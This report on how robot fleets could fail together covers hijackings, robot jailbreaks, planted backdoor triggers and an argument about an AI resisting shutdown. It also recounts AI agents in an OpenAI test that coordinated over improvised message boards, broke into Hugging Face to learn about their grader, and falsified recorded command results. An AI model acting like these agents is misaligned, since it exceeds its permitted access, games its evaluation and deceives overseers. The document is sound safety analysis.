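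The Pentagon plans to create an organisation to buy and use these weapons at scale. On 30 September Hegseth ordered it to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the Army wants autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still a proposal, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders have since set deadlines for the preparatory work.

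The most capable AI models are apparently not yet part of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in one. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence but that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them.

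Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument" on these weapons without deciding whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants a ban on weapons that target people directly and on weapons with unpredictable effects, which would cover some of the weapons most likely to attack their own side. Decisions under the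 convention require consensus, so any of its 128 member states could still block such a ban in 2028.

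## Could someone take over a fleet of robots?

Scharre's warning about mass fratricide included the possibility that an enemy could hack an army's weapons. Civilian robots are presumably less well protected than weapons, and researchers have taken control of several models since 2025. A hijacked robot, like the forklift in the imagined break-in at the bottling plant, works correctly but follows the attacker's commands.

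A fleet is an attractive target because one break-in can compromise thousands of robots. If a maker stores the same secret key in every robot, anyone who learns the key from one robot can use it on the others. An intruder who controls the source of the fleet's over-the-air updates can replace the software on every machine. A remote service that passes on commands from customers' phones may also pass on commands from an intruder. Robots that accept instructions by short-range radio can pass an attack to each other without an internet connection.

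An attacker could compromise many robots through a key, update or service they share, which is a common-cause failure. An attack can also spread from robot to robot in a cascade, which stops when no vulnerable robot is in range.

An intruder with access to a whole fleet could also choose when to attack, and send every machine a command in the same second. The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, by contrast, affected each car only when it encountered a school bus. Beta factors estimated from accidental failures are therefore a poor guide to attacks.

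### About 6,700 vacuum cleaners

The recent case involving the most machines was an accident. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, head of AI at a holiday property management company, wanted to use a PlayStation controller to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner made by the Chinese drone company DJI. He wrote an app with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. According to Sims (2026), in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*, the app gave him access to about 6,700 devices in 24 countries. DJI's servers also handled several thousand portable power stations, which brought the total to more than 10,000.

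Azdoufal could steer strangers' vacuums, look through their cameras, see floor plans of their homes and get past the PIN meant to protect a device. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) adds that the access included live sound. The encryption was working, but the servers didn't properly limit which machines a customer could reach after logging in.

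DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January. It began fixing its servers in early February, so owners didn't have to install anything. But the first fix did not reach every server. DroneXL (2026) reports that shortly after a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own, were still sending him data.

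DJI said that very few people had used the flaw, nearly all of them security researchers. Azdoufal has since found other weaknesses, one so serious that The Verge withheld the details. DJI later paid him $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

Someone who takes control of a robot vacuum can spy on a family but can hardly injure anyone. The case is still alarming because Azdoufal reached thousands of homes without trying to break into any of them. A heavier robot connected to a similar service could have done much more damage.

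### Robots that can infect each other

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot. The researchers said an infected robot could then find and take over others nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris said an attacker could also steal data and stop the owner from installing fixes.

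Nobody has published a reliable count of the exposed machines. Another team, from the security firm DARKNAVY, put sales of the G1 alone at more than 50,000, according to heise online's *39C3*. That looks far too high, since Unitree reported shipping just over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025.

Unitree handled the disclosure badly. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris, who had earlier found a hidden way into another Unitree robot dog, asked, "are they introducing vulnerabilities like this on purpose, or is it sloppy development?"

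The company responded better the following year, when Olivier Laflamme found a new set of flaws that gave him full control of a G1 from nearby. The hijacked robot could then attack other G1s in the same way. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. That fix probably blocked this route into every G1 at once, but the flaws in the robots' own software take longer to repair.

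Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds, and that the robot might then run into a child. However, he tested how an infection spreads on only two robots in one room, which shows that it can pass between them but not how far it would spread.

The distance depends on R, the average number of further robots that each hijacked robot takes over. If R is below 1, an attack that starts with one robot reaches an average of

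1 / (1 − R)

robots. With an R of 0.5, the total is two robots, and with 0.9 it is ten. Above 1, the infection can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable machines within range.

Suppose each infected robot in a warehouse could infect three others. If 80% of the robots already have the fix, R, the average number of robots each infected one goes on to infect, falls from 3 to 0.6, and the attack reaches 2.5 robots on average. A G1 alone in a university laboratory has no other robots to infect, however serious its flaw. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that spread depends on how owners configure, update and use their robots. R would be much higher in a city full of humanoids than among today's scattered ones, so the same flaw would become more dangerous as sales grow.

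### The humanoid that struck a dummy

At the GEEKCon security competition in Shanghai in autumn 2025, researchers from DARKNAVY, which is based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree robot with a spoken command and used it to attack another. The technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2025) reports that the second robot was offline, that the takeover took less than three minutes, and that a hijacked humanoid then punched a dummy to the ground.

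A journalist has also seen DARKNAVY take over a robot at close range. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes Qu Shipei of DARKNAVY hijacking a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. A light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and it stopped responding to its controller, so nobody could have used the controller to stop it when it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist.

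These demonstrations involved one or two machines. DARKNAVY's researchers Qu, Xu and Xiao claim a much wider reach in the summary of *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk they gave in Hamburg that December. They say they combined several flaws into a way to control any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker. If they are right, every Unitree robot online at the time was exposed. But they haven't publicly taken over thousands of strangers' robots to prove it, which would have been illegal in most countries.

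Unitree told the team that it could fix one of the flaws, in the G1's radio link, only in the next generation of hardware. Robots already in use will therefore keep the flaw, although an attacker has to be within radio range to exploit it. Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Qiao found that several competitors, including Deep Robotics and EngineAI, still didn't have one that December. DARKNAVY had gained control of one of Deep Robotics' robot dogs in an hour.

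These flaws exist partly because many of the robots began as research tools. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024. Makers often left remote access switched on because it helped developers test their programs, whereas car makers usually turn such functions off before they sell a car. On this view, the flaws come from the industry being young and should become rarer, but only if buyers start to demand security before they buy thousands of robots.

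### Attacks through the language model

Some robots use a language model to turn a spoken request into a plan, which gives an intruder another way to attack them. In 2024 a team at the University of Pennsylvania carried out some of the first robot jailbreaks, which use carefully worded requests to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Three robot systems, including a Unitree Go2, accepted harmful tasks they would normally refuse.

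The G1 robot uses a ChatGPT model to interpret voice commands. According to heise online, DARKNAVY researchers used sentences to make the model run commands with full rights over the robot's computer. This gave them control of the software around the model, so they no longer needed to manipulate the model itself.

An attacker doesn't always have to speak to a robot to interfere with it. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes experiments in which misleading text placed in a robot's surroundings affected self-driving, drone landing and object tracking without altering the underlying software. A single sign can therefore affect every robot that passes it, but the sign's owner can remove it once somebody notices the problem.

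Researchers at Binghamton University in New York planted a hidden instruction in a robot's language model and presented the work at IROS, a robotics conference, in 2026. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) explains that the model normally divides a request for a sliced apple into steps such as finding the apple, putting it on a board, picking up a knife and cutting. When the request contained a secret trigger word, the altered model gave the robot a plan to cut a replica human hand instead.

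In *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, Koetsier (2026) puts the attack's success rate at nearly 100% across various robot models. He adds that the altered model looked normal in security checks, so a buyer could test it for weeks without seeing anything wrong. The success rate applies only once someone has tampered with the model and the trigger has reached it, so it doesn't measure how often either would happen.

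Both conditions are easier to meet in a fleet. An operator might install the same ready-made model in all its robots, so an attacker would only have to tamper with it once. If the robots get their jobs from a common service, an attacker with access to that service could send the trigger to all of them at once. Without that access, someone would have to say the trigger word to each robot.

The Binghamton group also built a defence that uses a language model to look for signs of an attack before the robot acts. The researchers say it could catch attacks like theirs. Its detection rate alone wouldn't show how well it protects a fleet, because every copy makes the same mistakes. If a checker catches 95% of harmful plans in tests and 10,000 robots running it receive the same harmful plan, it may well catch the plan in nearly all of them or miss it in nearly all of them, rather than protecting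 9,500.

False alarms are another problem. If 10,000 robots each carry out 100 plans a day and the checker wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will interrupt about 10,000 tasks a day. An operator could respond by making the checker less strict, which would let more harmful plans through.

Buying robots from several makers would help against a tampered model that only one of them uses. It would help less against an altered picture that exploits a weakness in a part their robots share, such as the SigLIP image model. But an attack that carries over between models may not produce the movement the attacker wanted, because the same misreading might make one robot drop a cup and another stand still.

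### Who would want to do it?

Nobody appears to have documented a hijacking of civilian robots that caused mass casualties. In the best-known malicious case, which was closer to vandalism, someone took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes in 2024 and used them to shout obscenities and racial slurs at the owners.

Criminals usually want money, and they can demand a ransom for a stopped fleet without hurting anyone. Hurting people would bring more police attention and probably wouldn't raise the ransom. Spies have even less reason to make a robot attack someone, because the attack would reveal that they had access to its cameras. A terrorist might want casualties, but driving a van into a crowd takes much less skill than hijacking a fleet.

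These arguments make a massacre less likely, but they don't rule one out. A remote attacker can act from another country at little personal risk. Attacks also require less skill now, since Azdoufal used an AI assistant to write the app that reached thousands of homes. Even an intruder who only meant to stop a fleet could hurt people, as the delayed ambulance in San Francisco suggests.

Recorded Future considers it "almost certain" that a major incident involving robots and a cyberattack will happen within the next decade. Its examples are a long factory shutdown, a hijacked robot that injures a person, and a robot used to map a secret site. That forecast seems reasonable, but none of its examples involves mass casualties. The company also sells threat intelligence, so it benefits if buyers are worried.

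Scharre's concept of damage potential helps to compare these cases. The DJI flaw gave one person access to thousands of machines that could each do very little harm. The Unitree humanoid in Shanghai could knock a person down, but it was a single robot that the attackers had with them on a stage. No one has yet publicly demonstrated a takeover of many strangers' machines that could injure people.

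Connected cars come closest to that combination. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep from miles away while a journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving it on an American motorway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. To use invented numbers, if an intruder took control of 100,000 cars, 5% of them were moving, and one in 50 of the moving cars killed somebody, 100 people would die. Humanoids are slower and lighter, and most people could get out of their way, so taking over the same number of them would probably kill fewer people.

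### When the maker is the threat

A hostile state that controlled a robot maker could order it to send out an update without having to find a security flaw. The robots would accept the update as genuine. It could collect pictures from inside factories, stop the fleet on a chosen day, or change how the robots move. Most protections against outside intruders would not help, because they are designed to let the maker in.

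Makers can already disable machines in other countries. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, in Ukraine, and moved some of them to Chechnya, where they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, because the company had remote access for updates and diagnostics.

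A government has also used a supply chain to kill people. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had sold to the armed group Hezbollah through front companies exploded in Lebanon, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. The attack depended on explosives hidden in the pagers, which a software update can't add, but it shows that a government was willing to turn ordinary products into weapons.

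The evidence against Chinese robot makers is much weaker. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, found that Unitree robots send data to servers in China without notifying their owners. According to Recorded Future, the G1 does so every five minutes, and the data may include sound, video and maps of the surroundings. This would be useful for spying, but it doesn't show that anyone plans to make the robots attack. Carelessness explains the security flaws at least as well as malice does, since the same flaws let strangers hijack robots in China.

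A state would also lose a lot by using this power, because after one attack buyers everywhere would disconnect its robots and probably its cars and phones too. In peacetime, quietly collecting data is more valuable than attacking. A state would have less to lose if war had already broken out and trade had stopped. It might then consider stopping factories or blocking roads more useful than injuring random people.

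Recorded Future illustrates the risk with a story meant to alarm managers, in which an invented munitions company buys 100 foreign humanoids at about half the price of an American alternative. The robots send images of the plant abroad, and outside intruders later make some of them walk into a restricted area. The robots hurt nobody, but the company removes all 100 and loses weeks of production.

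Governments have begun to restrict foreign machines. Poland bars Chinese cars from military sites because of their sensors, and some American politicians want to declare Unitree a supply-chain risk. Sims says the Romo isn't sold in American shops because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned foreign-made drones. According to a headline on Koetsier's site, the market researcher IDC links an FCC robot ban to a 58% cut in American humanoid revenue and a shift of Chinese robots to Europe. If so, the ban may have moved some of the risk to other countries.

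A domestic maker is harder for a foreign government to command, but its robots can have the same kinds of flaws. If a country replaced several foreign suppliers with one domestic company, more of its robots would depend on a single update channel. Operators can reduce their dependence on any maker by keeping robots on an isolated network and switching off Bluetooth, as Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree's customers to do. But a robot cut off from its maker also stops receiving security fixes, unless someone checks and installs them by hand.

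## Could the AI that runs a robot choose to defy its operator?

Unlike an attack on a robot fleet, misalignment doesn't require a person who wants to misuse the robots. The unwanted aim comes from the AI system's own training, as with the imagined warehouse AI that learned to keep pallets moving regardless of the consequences.

A robot's AI could defy its operator without being conscious or hating anyone. A chess program gives up a pawn to save its queen because it rates positions without a queen as likely losses, not because it fears for the queen. A robot's AI could "choose" to keep people away from its off switch in the same sense, if it rated actions by their likely results and gave higher ratings to the ones that kept it running.

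### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems. When a task is too complicated to check step by step, they let the system act, measure the result and strengthen whatever behaviour led to a good measurement. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) points out that this can also strengthen behaviour that improves only the measurement, such as flattering the human judges.

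OpenAI gives a real example in a technical report from August 2026. It asked an agent, a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly. It earned a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

The main objection to this premise is that many robots learn differently. Vision-language-action models learn largely by imitating recordings of people steering a robot through a task. This training gives the model no score to raise by cheating, and the people in the recordings presumably never made the robot resist being switched off. A habit learned through rewards may also stay limited to tasks like the ones that produced it, without becoming a general aim. These objections apply to much of today's robotics, but they are weaker for robots that also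 learn by trial and error, or that take their plans from a language model trained with rewards.

The next premise is that being stopped interferes with almost any aim. A robot without power moves no pallets, and it cleans no floors either, so a system could resist a stop even if nobody had trained it to value its own survival. How much it would gain depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a system counts only its working minutes. There is a probability p that someone will stop it, a stop would cost it L minutes of work, and preventing the stop takes c minutes. Interfering pays if

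p × L > c

If there is a 10% chance that a robot will be stopped, and preventing the stop takes two minutes, interfering with the switch saves time on average only when a stop would lose more than 20 minutes of work. A system that plans five minutes ahead has an expected loss of only half a minute, so it leaves the switch alone. Over a whole eight-hour shift, the expected loss is up to 48 minutes, so a system that plans that far ahead can save time by interfering.

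The exceptions to "almost any aim" are aims that include accepting a stop, and developers can try to train a system to have them. In the example, a penalty worth more than 46 minutes of work would make interference a bad choice even for the system that plans a whole shift. But developers can only penalise the attempts they notice, so if they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

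The system must also be able to predict that someone might stop it, and have a way to prevent that. Current robots mostly do not meet this condition. A typical vision-language-action model produces a second or so of movement at a time (L in the formula), then starts again from new camera images. It may keep no record of the previous minute, and its task does not require it to predict its operator's plans. Such a model is in effect a short-sighted imitator and could not plot against anyone. Software also cannot override an emergency stop that physically cuts the power, although a robot with arms might block someone's way to the button.

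However, some robots now have a second model that plans for the first. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner from Google DeepMind that observes a room, works out the steps of a task, directs a vision-language-action model and tracks its progress. The tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The planner also detects people nearby and can ask them for help. Engineers have good safety reasons for adding these abilities, but the abilities also give the planner some of the knowledge about people that the argument requires. The tasks are still much shorter than the 20 minutes in the example, although software agents already work for days at a time.

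Finally, the behaviour has to survive the developers' attempts to remove it. If a robot blocked its off switch in a test, the developers would notice and train it not to. Christiano thinks this training could teach a system either to accept being stopped or to interfere only when nobody can catch and correct it, and he considers it unclear which. A system with some unrelated aim might also behave well during training so that developers leave that aim unchanged. He called his conclusions speculative, with probabilities in the "tens of percent", and expected clear experimental evidence to appear first if the problem was real.

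The argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding for some future robot, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%. The premise about knowledge and foresight is very unlikely to hold for the robots now in warehouses and homes, and that alone makes deliberate defiance by them very unlikely.

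### What the robot tests measure

Most published tests measure whether a model recognises danger. The largest is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They report that it contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, with some of the material taken from hospital injury reports. A model's score is the share of its safety judgements that match those of human assessors.

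The researchers also tested "constitutions", rules of safe behaviour written in ordinary language and placed at the start of a model's prompt. In 2009, roboticists asked about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws were in English and nobody could program that. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues found that automatic revisions to one constitution raised the model's agreement with human assessors from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, so the model still disagreed with the assessors about one time in six. The researchers created the situations specifically to raise safety questions, so this figure is not an accident rate.

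Models can also learn from questions like those in the test. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its planning model on examples like those in the benchmark. The general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash model scored about as well, so this training may have made little difference. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which added generated videos, more injury scenarios and questions about physical limits.

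The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing behavior. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a human for help when uncertain. Parada gives no scores for it, but calls the planner the company's safest robotics model so far in how it obeys safety limits and responds to people nearby.

Other tests measure whether models accept harmful commands. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2025 that every language model they tested approved at least one robot command that could cause serious harm. Several models approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from the person using it. The models were too willing to obey, which is a serious flaw but close to the opposite of defiance. Jailbreaks and planted triggers exploit this willingness.

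In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, in at least one case while controlling a robot dog.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a software test involved, by accident, thousands of copies of a model working for days, which no robot test has done. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer programs, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and to use only one specified weakness in its target program. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were apparently impossible.

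On 8 July an AI agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes where other agents would see them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that more than 50 agents were using the improvised message board within hours, and that about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack that broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

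The agents were trying to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained them. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
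|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the grader, and about 30% were mainly interested in solutions or records. Fortune (2026) and OpenAI described the attack as a search for answers. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since most agents had both motives. Either way, the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

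Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. A robot planner could likewise score well on ASIMOV, recognise that an action was wrong and still carry it out.

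METR had no access to the main model, a research version that OpenAI never intended to release. To read the transcripts, METR relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The broad facts are solid because they match OpenAI's report, but the count of motives is only a rough guide.

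OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which closely fits the definition of misalignment. The dispute is about how unusual the actions were. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

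That is an encouraging result, but OpenAI was testing its own models, and "can" may describe the best case. The behaviour had also emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. One of the investigators describes the attack as "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

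### Why most copies did not take part

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack, but most of the agents probably never found the board. The low overall percentages are therefore weak evidence that copies of a model behave quite differently from one another.

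Whether an agent took part depended largely on whether its task was impossible. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

The low overall share therefore offers little reassurance about a robot fleet, because the robots that behave well may not have encountered the trigger yet.

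### What carries over to robots

Robots can share a planner, just as OpenAI's agents shared a model. Google DeepMind (2026) offers its planner to outside developers through an online interface, so robots from different makers may run on it. The company also promotes teamwork between robots, which requires them to exchange information. Impossible tasks are common in physical work, because a shelf may be empty, a door locked or an aisle blocked.

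Other conditions were specific to the test. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, so attacking a computer system was close to their assigned work, whereas a warehouse robot's task gives it no reason to practise anything like assault. The agents could also easily try things thousands of times. A robot has one body and limited battery power, and anyone in the room can see its failed attempts. Its planner may be able to reason at length while the model that moves its arms can only carry out short, familiar motions.

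The incident is therefore better evidence that robots could cheat than that they could turn violent. Suppose a warehouse company scores its robots on completed jobs and deducts points each time a safety sensor stops them. A planner could learn to mark blocked jobs as finished, which would be a nuisance. It could also learn to take routes where people stay outside the sensors' view, and pass those routes on to the rest of the fleet. The planner would not be aiming to hurt anyone, but the routes would be more dangerous because the robots would avoid the stops that protect people. Nobody has reported a fleet doing this.

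### Would copies coordinate, or only make the same mistake?

During training in May, OpenAI's agents used a shared software store to leave each other notes. OpenAI switched to an empty store on 6 July. Two days later, new agents set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second had no information about the first. Other agents separately invented personal mailboxes. None of this required a plan, because similar models with the same problem can arrive at the same solution. The agents may also have learned the habit in training. OpenAI thinks it grew out of training in which the models used an official tool for working together, and says that later training rewarded some of the unofficial communication too.

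Once the agents could exchange messages, they began to coordinate. One sent out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. After one agent found a method that worked against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The agents also got in each other's way, overwrote each other's work and accidentally impersonated one another.

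In principle, copies could also coordinate without messages. Christiano describes systems that would fail if one acted alone against humans but could succeed if they acted together. Each would behave well as long as it expected the others to, and might stop when it expected them to stop. Copies might be unusually good at this, since each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself. The Hugging Face incident provides no evidence either way, because its agents communicated openly.

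A shared mistake and a coordinated one would look different to a robot operator who knew what to check:

| What to check | Copies making the same mistake | Copies coordinating through messages |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each robot fails when it meets the trigger | Failures follow messages from other robots |
| Behaviour | Robots in the same situation do the same thing | Robots divide the work between them |
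| One robot tested alone | It fails in the same way | It may behave normally |
| Cutting the links between robots | Failures continue | Failures become rarer |

An operator with 1,000 robots could cut the links between a random 500 of them. If 5% of the robots in each half misbehaved, the cause would probably be a shared error. If 5% of the isolated robots misbehaved and 60% of the connected ones did, messages would be making the problem much worse. But ordinary traffic jams can produce a similar pattern, so the operator would still have to read the messages. The experiment would also miss copies of the AI that coordinated by predicting each other, because they would misbehave in both halves.

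Coordination among agents may first look like a minor technical problem. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

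Machines may also alter the records an operator depends on. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents falsified some recorded results of their own commands. These were small and obvious tests, and the agents said they meant to fool the automated grader rather than people. But the same records could also have misled an investigator, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

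## What keeps a fault from becoming a mass accident?

An operator can't rely on a robot's records if its software can falsify them, so some protections have to work independently of that software. The most dependable is to make the machine too weak, slow or light to injure anyone, because this limits the harm from malfunctions, misjudgements, hijackings and misaligned AI alike. Other protections stop the machine when something goes wrong or keep the fault from reaching the rest of the fleet, but nearly all of them can fail in many machines at once.

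### Limits on force, speed and mass

The kinetic energy of a moving robot is half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. A 60 kg robot has 120 joules at 2 metres a second and 30 at 1 metre a second. Cobot, an American company, makes wheeled robots that push hospital carts and sort factory parts. Its chief executive, Brad Porter, said in the Journal article carried by Mint that the robots move at walking speed and lack the grip strength to crush anything.

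These limits are most reliable when they are physical, because an intruder or a faulty update can raise a speed limit that exists only in software but cannot make a small motor more powerful.

But many jobs need force. Lifting a 20 kg box takes about 196 newtons, while international guidance for robots that share a workspace with people allows about 140 newtons of steady force on a hand. A robot that can carry the box can therefore trap a hand dangerously hard, so its designers need sensors or software to prevent that. Even a gentle arm can cause serious injury if it is holding a knife. If the designers set a limit too high, they repeat the mistake in every robot they sell.

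### A safety controller separate from the AI

In many robots, the safety circuit includes a safety controller, a simple computer that can slow the robot as well as stop it. The one in Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot, meets "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That level allows less than one dangerous failure of a safety function per million hours.

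One robot working around the clock would take 114 years to run for a million hours, while a fleet of 10,000 would reach that total in just over four days. Most safety controller failures would hurt nobody, because the robot would also have to do something dangerous before anyone repaired the controller.

The safety controller also has to act while the robot is still far enough from a person to stop in time. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot approaches at 1 metre a second, its controller takes 0.2 seconds to react and its brakes take another 0.4 seconds to stop it, the person covers 0.96 metres in that time and the robot 0.4. The controller therefore has to act when they are at least 1.36 metres apart. For a robot moving at 2 metres a second with equally strong brakes, the distance is 2.8 metres.

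A separate controller protects against misjudgement and misalignment because it enforces the same limits regardless of why the AI gave a command. It also protects against hijacking if the intruder can't change its settings, and against a broken part if cutting the power stops the movement. But it can enforce only fairly simple rules. For example, it can measure how close a person is without detecting that the robot is holding out a blade.

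Identical controllers share any mistake in those rules, as the forklifts in the bottling plant presumably did. Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that locate people and work out their posture by combining information from several sources, which can include cameras mounted around the workspace. This lets the robots react more precisely, but one misaligned ceiling camera could mislead every robot beneath it. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, requires designers to check duplicate safety channels for shared weaknesses, but only within a single machine.

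### Emergency stops and their limits

There are two main kinds of emergency stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A Category 1 stop, which Digit has, keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power.

An emergency stop button that physically cuts the power works against all four causes if somebody can reach it in time. A stop command sent by radio is less reliable, since the humanoid that DARKNAVY hijacked no longer responded to its controller. Buttons are also less practical for large fleets, because ten workers can't reach 500 robots quickly enough. The protection ends when somebody resets the machine, which police suspect happened in Goseong while a man was still inside.

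For a humanoid, the stop itself can be dangerous. A 90 kg robot (about 200 pounds) with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has 45 joules of kinetic energy when walking at 1 metre a second. If someone cuts the power and it falls, it releases almost 800 joules. A Category 1 stop could give it time to crouch first, but crouching requires working balance software. If that software has failed, as it may have in the humanoid that thrashed on a crane, a Category 1 stop leaves it in control of powered motors for longer. Dexmate, a Californian maker, avoids the problem by mounting its robots' arms on a heavy wheeled base.

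A car that stops in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it. A driver doing 100 km/h covers about 42 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, and needs another 55 metres to stop on a dry road. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 55 km/h. Stopping on the hard shoulder or in a side street is a better minimal risk condition, but the car can get there only if its steering and enough of its sensors still work.

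A drone in flight can't stop safely by cutting its power. If its motors stop 50 metres up, it hits the ground about three seconds later at up to 110 km/h. Designers therefore program drones to hover, land or fly home, but hovering drains the battery, landing requires clear ground and flying home requires navigation. A fallback that is safe for one drone may be unsafe for a fleet. If 200 delivery drones lost their connection and all flew back to the same depot, they might collide above it.

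### Sending an update to a few robots first

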